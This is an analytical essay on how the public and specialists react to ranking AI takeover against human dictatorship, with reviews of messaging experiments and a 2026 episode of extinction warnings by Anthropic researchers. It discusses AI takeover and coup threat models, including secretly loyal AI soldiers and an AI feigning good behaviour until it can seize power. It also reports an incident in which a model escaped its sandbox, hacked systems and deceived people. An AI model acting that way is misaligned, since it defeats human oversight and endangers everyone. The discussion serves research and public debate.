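| Chance of takeover (p) | M = 0 | M = 20 | M = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 96 | 97.5 |
| 10% | 90 | 92 | 95 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | 75 |
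| 90% | 10 | 28 | 55 |

A person who puts D at 60 and M at 0 would choose the Nazis over a coin flip, but would choose the gamble if the chance of takeover were 5%. So we can't tell from Shear's post whether he would have accepted a real dictator in 2023. At 5%, the bottom of his own range, he would have done so only if he put D above 95, with M still at 0.

Shear can be defended without giving Nazi rule a value of more than 50, which sounds absurd. Many people refuse to stake everything they have on a coin flip even when the odds favour them, and they may feel the same about the future. Shear may also have thought that more than humanity was at risk, since he had described AI as a "universe-destroying bomb". If a runaway AI also wiped out other civilisations, M could be far below 0. With M at −100, the right-hand side for a coin flip is −50 + 50 = 0, and any dictatorship with a value above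 0 would be preferable.

If M is 0, someone who thinks Nazi rule would be worse than nothing would take the gamble at any odds. D is also an average, which hides how unevenly the harm would fall. The Nazis murdered Jews and Roma and planned to starve or enslave much of eastern Europe. A future with an average value of 60 could still exclude the peoples they meant to destroy, and members of those groups have good reason to object when someone else calculates the average.

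Disputes about p are disputes about facts, such as whether engineers can control very capable systems. Disputes about D and M are partly factual too, though they are usually described as disputes about values. As with communist rule, much depends on how long the dictatorship would last. Suppose life under it is worth 10, but with probability q freedom returns soon enough for the whole future to be worth 100. Then D = 100q + 10(1 − q), which exceeds 50 only if q is more than about 44%. Two people with the same values could disagree about whether D is 15 or 80 because only one of them expects the regime to collapse.

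M also depends on both a factual question, whether an AI that took over would kill people or leave them alone, and a question of values, whether a civilisation of thriving AIs would be worth as much as a human one. One participant in a forum debate on the subject guessed that AIs that took over would achieve 10% to 30% of the value that humans would, and that aliens would achieve 50% to 90%. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, called the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial point of view. Someone who agreed with him might raise M from 0 to 80 without changing any prediction about what the AI would do. On a coin flip, D would then have to exceed 90 instead of 50.

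### Davidson's argument that human takeover could be worse

Davidson argues, in effect, that M may be greater than D. If so, no value of p could justify choosing the dictatorship, because even the worst result of the gamble would be better. He made the case in rough notes called "Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover", which he posted on forums where AI safety researchers discuss their work.

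He first compared the character of humans and AIs, arguing that people often fall far short of their own moral standards, while the AI models of the time were on the whole more patient, honest and unselfish than most humans. He thought this was because evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, as ordinary life still does, whereas developers can choose what to reward in training and can watch an AI far more closely than anyone can watch a person. He added that someone who seized the world would probably be worse than a typical human, because people who crave that much power are more likely to be ruthless.

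Davidson recognised that the AI would not be typical either. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that the AI's training had failed, so the good behaviour of ordinary models might be a poor guide to how that AI would behave. Developers might also train future systems much more to get results and much less to be nice. He concluded that human takeover could plausibly be worse, but didn't claim to be sure.

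An AI's good manners are weaker evidence than even this concession implies, because an AI waiting for a chance to seize power would have every reason to behave well until then. A human dictator, however nasty, would probably share some tastes with the rest of us, including a liking for company. With the resources of many planets, the dictator could make everyone else prosperous while giving up almost nothing. The AI, by contrast, might have goals that involve no conscious beings at all.

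An AI that is indifferent to people might leave a future worth about zero, but a vengeful human ruler could keep people alive to punish them. The worst human dictatorships could therefore be much worse than a typical AI takeover, even if the average dictatorship were better. Anyone comparing the two has to say whether they mean the average or the worst case.

The two outcomes are also hard to treat as separate, because a human dictatorship could lead to AI takeover. In *46*, an episode of an AI safety podcast, Davidson told Filan (2025) that a president might stage a successful coup with robot soldiers that seemed loyal but were secretly misaligned, and that the AIs would later replace the president. He said that whether this would be better or worse than keeping the president was a matter of "various philosophical considerations". This possibility weakens the case for accepting a dictator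 as protection against AI. If a dictatorship worth 60 had a 50% chance of ending this way, and AI takeover (M) were worth 0, its expected value would be only about 30.

### Why an AI-backed dictatorship might last

Sidney Hook feared a worldwide tyranny partly because it would have a monopoly of nuclear weapons and a clever secret police. Davidson's reason is that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, but with capable enough AI they could replace anyone who refused, including soldiers. He gave the example of military rulers in Ghana, who returned power to a more democratic government after discontent spread through society, because they couldn't run the country without cooperation.

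A coup may not need many soldiers to begin with. Davidson relied on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that troops try to join whichever side they expect to win. A small group that captures the radio station and announces victory can succeed if nobody contradicts it. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, likewise says that a few battalions have sometimes been enough. Davidson thought that if a tenth of an army's robots were secretly loyal to one person, and the rest were programmed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the loyal tenth could win.

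Much of this is speculative. He knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over its country, and he acknowledged that a coup by an AI company has little historical precedent. He expected AI to change this because an AI company could supply both the weapons and the soldiers.

The publicity for The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025), a rebroadcast of another interview with Davidson, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10%. In the interview with Filan, Davidson ranked such coups second in importance to AI takeover but more important "on the margin", meaning that an extra person could do more good by working on them. This is consistent with his January notes, which compared how bad the outcomes would be, because in the later ranking he also considered how likely they are and how many people are already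 trying to prevent them.

Davidson has said that coups would deserve more work even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. To see how, suppose an AI takeover would lose 100 points and has a 5% chance, for an expected loss of 5, while a coup would lose 10 points and has a 10% chance, for an expected loss of 1. If an extra researcher's usefulness depends on the expected loss divided by the number of people already working on the problem, the researcher is more useful working on coups whenever AI takeover has more than five times as many people as coups do. The 5% is invented and the formula is crude, but the example shows that a person can campaign mainly against dictatorship while thinking that AI takeover is worse.

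### One AI project or several

Governments may have to decide whether to merge the leading AI companies into a single project, which could lower the risk of AI takeover while raising the risk of permanent human dictatorship, or the reverse. They are unlikely to face a direct choice between the two. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Hadshar and Davidson, considers a merger of all Western work on artificial general intelligence.

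The main safety argument for merging is that the companies would no longer have to race each other. A project with no Western rival could spend more time on testing and might stop at the most dangerous point. It might also be harder to steal from, since it would have only one set of systems to guard. The note gives reasons to doubt both advantages. China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the project's models. Competition also has some benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

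The danger of dictatorship comes from the same lack of rivals. Few people outside the project would have the expertise to notice that someone had made its AIs secretly loyal to one person. The project could also keep its best systems to itself, because no competitor would be selling anything similar. And it would probably be close to the president, since the government would have only one project to deal with.

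Hadshar and Davidson's best guess was that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though they called this very uncertain. They put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10% and had not modelled the tradeoff between misalignment and concentration of power. One reader objected that the conclusion depends on that low figure, because a concentration of human power matters only if humans keep control of the AI. The objection is fair, and the note lists the relative size of the risks among the ways it could be wrong.

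Even if people agreed on which catastrophe is worse, that would not settle the matter. If M is 0 and a project lowers the chance of AI takeover by 4 percentage points but raises the chance of permanent dictatorship by 5, the gain from the lower takeover risk is 0.04 × 100 = 4 points.

- Someone who puts D at 40 counts the loss as 0.05 × 60 = 3 points and should support the project.
- Someone who puts D at 10 counts the loss as 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 points and should oppose it.

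Both of them think dictatorship is better than AI takeover.

Hadshar and Davidson suggested a compromise in which the central project would do only pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of building a model) and safety testing. It would have to share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. They were not confident that such limits would hold, and asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them.

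Many other safeguards involve no such tradeoff. Audits for secret loyalties and security against insiders tampering with a model might each catch either a scheming executive or a misaligned AI. An advocate can argue for these measures without ranking the two outcomes. Davidson has also suggested that people who doubt that AI will become misaligned might support a slowdown because they fear coups. This is reasonable because fear of tyrants is older and more familiar than fear of machines, but it is a guess about what would persuade people.

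An advocate who ranks the outcomes reveals, or seems to reveal, whose power they would tolerate. A listener who hears that dictatorship is better than AI takeover may infer that the speaker wants one company or government to control AI, especially if the speaker works for it. People in countries without a leading AI company have an extra reason to worry, because they would have no vote over the project even if it stayed under democratic control. The opposite ranking leads listeners to suspect that the speaker would be content to let machines rule. Axios's report of November 2026 about some Anthropic employees gave that suspicion much wider publicity.

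### How specialists and outsiders reacted

Specialists treated Davidson's ranking as a claim to examine. Filan spent much of their conversation asking how coups work, which kinds of AI would make them easier and whether progress on alignment would help the plotters. When Davidson said that coups should come second to AI takeover, Filan called this interesting and asked whether coups were worse than terrorism or just more likely. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, also interviewed Davidson on its podcast. There is no sign that people whose main worry was AI takeover trusted him less because of his argument.

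The people who saw Shear's post in the original discussion had apparently reacted just as calmly. They were used to strange hypothetical choices, and someone there had asked for one. In November, people who wanted to know what sort of man was now running OpenAI read the same sentence and took it as evidence about his character. Participants in the trolley experiments treated a stranger's answer to a dilemma the same way.

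The two cases differ in more than their audiences, so it is hard to tell how much the audience mattered. Shear named the Nazis, wrote one sentence and had just taken charge of a famous company. Davidson wrote in abstract terms, gave reasons and had no power that a newspaper would want to investigate. He also proposed ways to stop anyone from seizing control, which few people would oppose in principle. A head of state who made Davidson's argument in a speech might get quite a different reaction.

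The reaction to Shear doesn't clearly support the prediction that speakers lose more trust when people doubt their motives than when people doubt their expertise. VentureBeat and Gizmodo mostly criticised his judgement, which is closer to a charge of incompetence than of dishonesty. Futurism came closer to questioning his motives when it asked what he believed in private. These are the opinions of a few journalists, and nobody surveyed the public about Shear during his three days in the job.

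No published poll appears to have asked the public to choose between a permanent human dictatorship and an AI takeover. The poll that Shear replied to was open to anyone who saw it, so its results can't represent the public. The nearest precedent is the British Gallup poll during the Berlin crisis, in which 48% declined to choose between communist rule and nuclear war. A similar share might refuse to choose between a dictator and an AI, and a pollster would have to record those refusals separately from "don't know" answers. The question would also need to state how likely each outcome was and whether people would survive the takeover. Otherwise, two respondents could give the same answer while imagining different futures.

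## Experiments comparing extinction warnings with other messages about AI

Researchers have repeatedly tested the message that AI could cause human extinction, which is simpler than Shear's or Davidson's. They showed people headlines, essays, slogans and scripts, and sometimes compared the reactions with those to messages about jobs or children. Some tests suggest that extinction warnings work well, but in one they were the weakest of six themes.

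### Effects on concern

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to make the public more aware of extinction risks, ran some of the first tests in April 2023. It showed each of seven news items to 50 Americans and questioned them before and after. One item was Yudkowsky's essay in Time, which ranks one catastrophe above another, so this study comes closest to testing a real ranking.

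After people read the essay, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was 11 percentage points higher, the largest rise for any item. Another Time article, by Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, raised the estimate by about 4 points. Concern rose by 1.3 points out of 10 after each article.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* found that, across all the items, the share of participants who wanted AI companies to pause for six months rose from 24% to 39%. Among those who read Yudkowsky's piece, the stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause rose by 1.5 points out of 10, which tied for the largest increase. But the scale ran from "definitely not voting" to "certain to vote", so someone eager to vote against the pause would also have scored high.

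The essay raised concern despite the passage about airstrikes. It is unclear whether the passage made the essay more or less effective, because the two Time articles differed in many other ways. Only 50 participants read each article, so a comparison could reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation. There was no control group. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and one commenter pointed out that its users are unusually liberal and well educated. More than 80% of those asked expressed some trust in Time, but the Observatory did not ask whether they trusted Yudkowsky.

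These results are now mainly of historical interest. The Existential Risk Observatory regularly asks Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction and counts how many mention AI. The share rose from about 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, and *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that it had doubled again in a later survey of 300 people. In its latest update, the Observatory thought awareness was growing faster than in the previous two years. The same essay might change fewer minds today, because more readers have already heard the argument.

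In 2024, two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three much larger experiments with control groups, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Of the 10,800 participants, all but 1,500 were American. Some read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

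The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, but Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this:

- In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points out of 5.
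- In the second, they lowered ratings of how much those harms would matter, by 0.42 points out of 10. This narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests.
- In the third and largest, neither effect was reliable.

Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. But the experiments measured private opinion. Extinction warnings could still crowd out other subjects in a legislature, which has time for only a few bills, even if voters can worry about both kinds of harm.

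A live speaker had more effect on people who were new to the subject. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The moderator, Kestin, then questioned him for about 35, raising objections that he had collected beforehand, and the audience had the last 13. Kestin and Soares found that the change in people's estimates of the risk depended on how much they had already heard about it:

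| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change in estimated risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could make more use of the objections, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better. Two people are too few to establish this.

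The share of the audience that strongly agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But 93% had agreed at least somewhat before Soares spoke, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Because the audience was self-selected and there was no control group, the results are only a rough guide to how other people would react.

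The Harvard audience heard objections and Soares's answers to them. Unanswered objections may do more damage. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, read one of eleven short arguments and gave a new estimate. In the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. In the main round, without counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by only 1.3 percentage points. The public normally hears an advocate's statement with an opponent's reply, so tests that leave out the reply probably exaggerate the statement's effect.

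### Jobs and children against extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the least favourable result for extinction warnings. The study tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions that each showed four randomly chosen messages, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person therefore saw a typical message about three times, usually alongside different ones. A message that people picked as most likely and least likely equally often would score zero.

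Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last overall. Extinction messages were last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The result for weapons suggests that people do not reject every message about catastrophe. The weapons messages appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, perhaps because a human attacker with a terrible weapon is a familiar danger. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about The Day After, the 1983 television film about nuclear war. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

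Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people avoid extinction messages because thinking about death makes them defensive. They admit they have no direct evidence of this for AI, and the large review of fear appeals found no conditions under which frightening messages reliably backfired. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower the score for the whole theme. This happened with the mental health theme, where people disliked a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

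People who care about jobs may not respond to further warnings about them. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that participants worried about their work but saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely thought of political action. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes similar evidence from a March 2024 experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They told some people that experts expected AI capable of replacing many kinds of worker by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. The nearer dates made little difference to how worried people were and did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

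The two results are compatible if people already worry about jobs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* found that voters leaned towards economic disruption when asked whether they worried more about that or about AI falling out of human control. A message about jobs can beat other slogans because it matches an existing worry, even if it doesn't increase that worry.

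Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce catastrophic risks too. They hope that anger about chatbots harming children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could also protect against catastrophe. They acknowledge that such a campaign might achieve only age limits for chatbots. Advocates who leave extinction out of their message could therefore win a law that does little to prevent extinction.

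### Famous names and a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

In the first round, warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei failed to convince conservatives. In the second, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox (a closed testing environment), hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed future dangers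 as fearmongering.

The incident may not be the only reason the second script did better. That script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious gives no sample size, and focus groups are usually small.

The successful script began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then described the incident, and only then mentioned catastrophes, including people using AI to gain control over others and AI becoming a threat by itself. It did not say which of these two dangers was worse, and it ended with specific remedies, such as government tests and a way to switch off AI in a crisis. Conservatives accepted these remedies more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States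 did, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

AI Impacts also found that, of its eleven arguments, the one from expert opinion did least to raise people's estimates of the risk. That argument was that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. Participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, so some of them may have lowered theirs towards the experts' figure, as one commenter suggested. Citing such a figure could therefore reassure people who had expected a higher one.

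A climate change experiment helps explain why evidence may work better than famous names. Kim (2025), in *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, divided 1,435 people into groups, some of which read about the effects of climate change on Miami. One version explained how scientists reached their conclusions, and another relied mainly on the scientists' authority. Readers accepted the explained version more readily, apparently because it felt less like being told what to think. But they were no more willing to support climate policies.

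### How specialists differ from the public

AI experts have their own reasons for doubting extinction warnings. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers.

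Seventy-seven per cent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. At least 20% agreed with both statements (77 + 43 − 100). An advocate could probably get these experts to support safety research but might lose their support by calling extinction almost certain.

The experts disagreed mainly about what future AI will be like. Some saw it as a tool that people can switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Asked how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that people overstate the risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. The least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the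 name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources.

Field suggests that advocates start by explaining such concepts. That could help, but the link between familiarity and worry doesn't show that learning the concepts causes worry, since worried people have more reason to study them. The Harvard experts, who said they knew the arguments well, did not become more worried after hearing Soares.

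The survey went to 1,090 people, and only about a tenth replied. About ten of them were safety researchers, most from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also belonged to. In the survey, 42% of experts agreed that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, but fewer may agree now because the answers date from before the rapid progress of 2026.

Specialists who hear one catastrophe ranked above another are likely to ask whether AI could escape control, while members of the public more often ask why AI should take priority over the problems they already have.

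### Objections to comparing AI with other disasters

The clearest evidence of this comes from people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) describes a survey in which Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed the statement to 1,101 Americans and asked why they agreed or disagreed. The researchers sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed.

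The most common objection, from 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more. Many named climate change, and others objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. About 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Younger people were more likely than older people to say other problems mattered more (43% versus 28%).

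The statement only placed AI "alongside" the other dangers, but some people evidently read it as saying that all three were equally bad. A statement that AI is worse than nuclear war would probably provoke more objections of this kind. One respondent offered an opposite ranking, saying that governments using AI against their own people were a much greater danger than a rogue AI.

These answers do not show that the comparison put anyone off. In an earlier and more representative survey by the same organisation, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Those who disagreed might have done so even if the statement had not mentioned nuclear war, and they might still support rules for AI. People are also often wrong about their own reasons. Moss and Sleegers recommended an experiment comparing messages with and without the other disasters.

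A small pilot by Noah Wilson included a text that ranked AI above other catastrophes, though the pilot wasn't designed to test the effect of ranking. Wilson gave 100 people, 20 of them friends and relatives, one of four texts about AI risk. One cited the philosopher Toby Ord's view that AI is more likely to cause extinction than nuclear war, engineered pandemics or climate change, which ranks the dangers only by likelihood. Across all four texts, 79% of readers said they had become more concerned and about 80% more supportive of regulation. The results did not differ significantly between texts, but with only 25 readers per text, the pilot could have detected only a large difference.

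### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the conflict disappears when the tests are set beside what they compared and measured.

| Test | Comparison | Main measure | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | The same people before reading | Concern, estimated risk, support for a pause | A non-profit that warns about extinction |
| Hoes and Gilardi | People who read other headlines or none | Perceived ability, likelihood and impact | University researchers |
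| Kestin and Soares | The same people before the talk | Estimated risk, confidence, priority | The moderator and the speaker |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Other messages | Which message people say would make them act | Two non-profits and a campaign agency |
| Engagious | An earlier script | Reactions during the script and in discussion | A research firm that names no sponsor |
| AI Impacts | The same people before reading | Estimated risk, how compelling the argument seemed | A research group concerned with AI risk |
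| Wilson | None | People's own account of how they had changed | An advocate of a mass movement for AI safety |

Trippenbach and colleagues' test lacked a control group that saw no message, so it cannot show whether extinction messages help, harm or do nothing. An extinction message can raise concern and still rank last among the messages tested. Suppose that 10% of people would sign a petition on AI safety without seeing any message, 20% after a message about extinction and 30% after one about jobs. The extinction message doubles the share of people who sign, but the test would rank it below the jobs message.

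People who are concerned about AI also often don't act on that concern. In the poll by The Argument, most of the voters who thought extinction likely did not treat AI as a leading issue. People are also poor judges of what persuades them. AI Impacts included a dummy argument, merely that AI might contribute a great deal to music, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. This is a reason for caution about Wilson's results and any test that asks people which message would make them act.

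Several of the tests that favour extinction warnings were run by people who issue those warnings. Hoes and Gilardi had no such campaign to defend, and they found modest effects, but they used five headlines, a weaker treatment than an essay or an hour with a speaker. The Seismic Foundation, which led the work on jobs and children, wants the public to press for rules on AI, including rules against catastrophe. It therefore had no obvious reason to make extinction messages look bad, but its paper argues for a campaign strategy and uses the test to support it.

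### What remains untested

No published experiment appears to have varied how a message about AI ranks catastrophes, or to have changed the proposed remedy while keeping the warning the same. None of the tests in the table measured whether people thought the speaker was expert or honest. Researchers have had large enough samples to test these effects. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes survey experiments with 7,867 Americans, but all the messages concerned how AI works and the biases in it. Clearer Thinking included authoritarian control and concentration of power in a study of 16 public concerns about AI, but how much people worry about each danger does not show which they would accept to avoid another.

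A suitable experiment would attribute every statement to the same person and assign participants at random to one of three versions:

- AI could cause human extinction.
- Extinction by AI would be worse than a permanent human dictatorship.
- People should accept a permanent human dictatorship to avoid extinction by AI.

Half of each group would also read that the speaker wants independent safety tests, and the other half that the speaker wants a worldwide halt, with airstrikes if necessary. Participants would rate the speaker's expertise and honesty separately, say whether they support the remedy, and have a chance to sign a real petition. Some could read an opponent's shortened version instead of the original.

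Researchers would need about 400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of trust of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions. The six combinations of statement and remedy would take about 2,400 people, roughly as many as Beall and colleagues recruited to study Dr Wilson. Testing whether a ranking reduces trust in the speaker more when the proposed remedy is airstrikes than when it is safety tests would take about twice as many, because it compares two differences, each with its own random error.

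## The September 2026 extinction warnings by Anthropic researchers

In September 2026, Americans could judge real speakers rather than anonymous test messages. On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because he thought AI developers were gambling with everyone's lives. That night, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what he said. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days.

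### What the three researchers said

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training new models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because their rivals would be less careful.

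*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted the most alarming passage, in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. He added, "No other human activity poses this level of danger."

That last sentence ranks catastrophes, though mildly. Coxon gave no probability. Like David King, who called climate change more serious than terrorism, he ranked his own subject first without asking anyone to accept another disaster.

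Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Marks, who leads another safety team and was writing in a personal capacity, said extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Neither man repeated the claim that AI was the most dangerous human activity.

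Coxon's position was narrower than many summaries suggest. He told CNN that current AI was not yet a threat to civilisation, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later.

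Whether AI is the most dangerous activity depends on the probabilities. Among the eight billion people now alive, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 800 million lives. A nuclear war that killed five billion people would match that if it had a 16% chance of happening in the same decade. Someone who accepted Hubinger's 10% but put the chance of such a war at 20% would rank nuclear weapons first, unless they also counted future generations.

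Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* made the same objection without the arithmetic. It mentioned continuing greenhouse gas emissions and a current war in which one side has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Americans who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023 had also often said other problems mattered more.

### Insiders and their interests

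Much of what the September warnings said was familiar. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, listed earlier warnings by people better known than Coxon, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" in a post that got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, which got about a million views in two days.

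Unlike most of them, Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. Employees have to stay for six months before they own any, and he left after four. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that other researchers had resigned over safety, but after years of work and presumably with their shares secured. Coxon still had a stake in the industry through his OpenAI shares, although he said he was leaving it altogether.

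Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, but they were criticising their own industry while their employer was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* said Hubinger's post might complicate the sale. The computer scientist Cal Newport found current employees' agreement more shocking than the resignation. A company can dismiss one departing employee as disgruntled, but that is harder when the head of its alignment research says the employee is right.

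Experiments suggest that people trust speakers more when they argue against their own interests, and some commentators gave Coxon credit for this. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised much of his post but praised him for giving up the shares, which protected him from the charge of profiting from what he condemned. Hubinger had no such protection, and according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw his post as either a terrible gaffe or a calculated attempt to market Anthropic through fear.

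This fits the prediction that speakers gain more trust when they lose something by giving a warning. But the only evidence is commentators' opinions, and the two men also wrote different things. Hubinger defended his employer's efforts, which may have made him sound more like a spokesman.

### Supporters and critics

Other specialists soon backed the warning. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a "not unreasonable" estimate of the risk of extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who was then joining its board, wrote that people would probably lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment improved, and that most people could then die. VandeHei and Allen called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models.

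American politicians from both major parties also took the risk seriously. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called it "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Some critics objected that Coxon had given them nothing to check. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected it to lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that he had revealed no private information about either company. Forlini wanted documents, examples of misconduct, or at least a proposal for a law. Coxon mainly asked other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", which is of little use to readers who don't work at an AI company.

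Fear appeals tend to work better when they include advice that people can follow. Because Coxon offered so little advice, other people added their own remedies. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and people on social media told each other to call their legislators. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic must not sell shares until somebody had investigated the claims of "the whistleblower". Even people who disliked the company's politics could thus use a warning that lacked a remedy. Anthropic still published its filing on 26 October.

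Other critics suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations, or of inviting regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called the episode "an op" but said people should take the concerns seriously whatever the motive.

The charge is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's admission that his company had no plan for controlling superintelligence, since investors would hardly welcome that admission. But Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to disclose serious risks in their prospectuses anyway, so it may have hurt the company less than it seems. Coxon forfeited shares, which counts against the charge in his case but doesn't show that his forecast is right.

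The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, rejected the warning two days after it appeared. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he spoke of a "doom loop" and described Coxon's message as a collection of existing fears in one well-written tweet. He thought markets, industry cooperation and contact with government could limit the harm. The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military uses of its models and was moving its classified work elsewhere, so he was not a neutral judge of the company.

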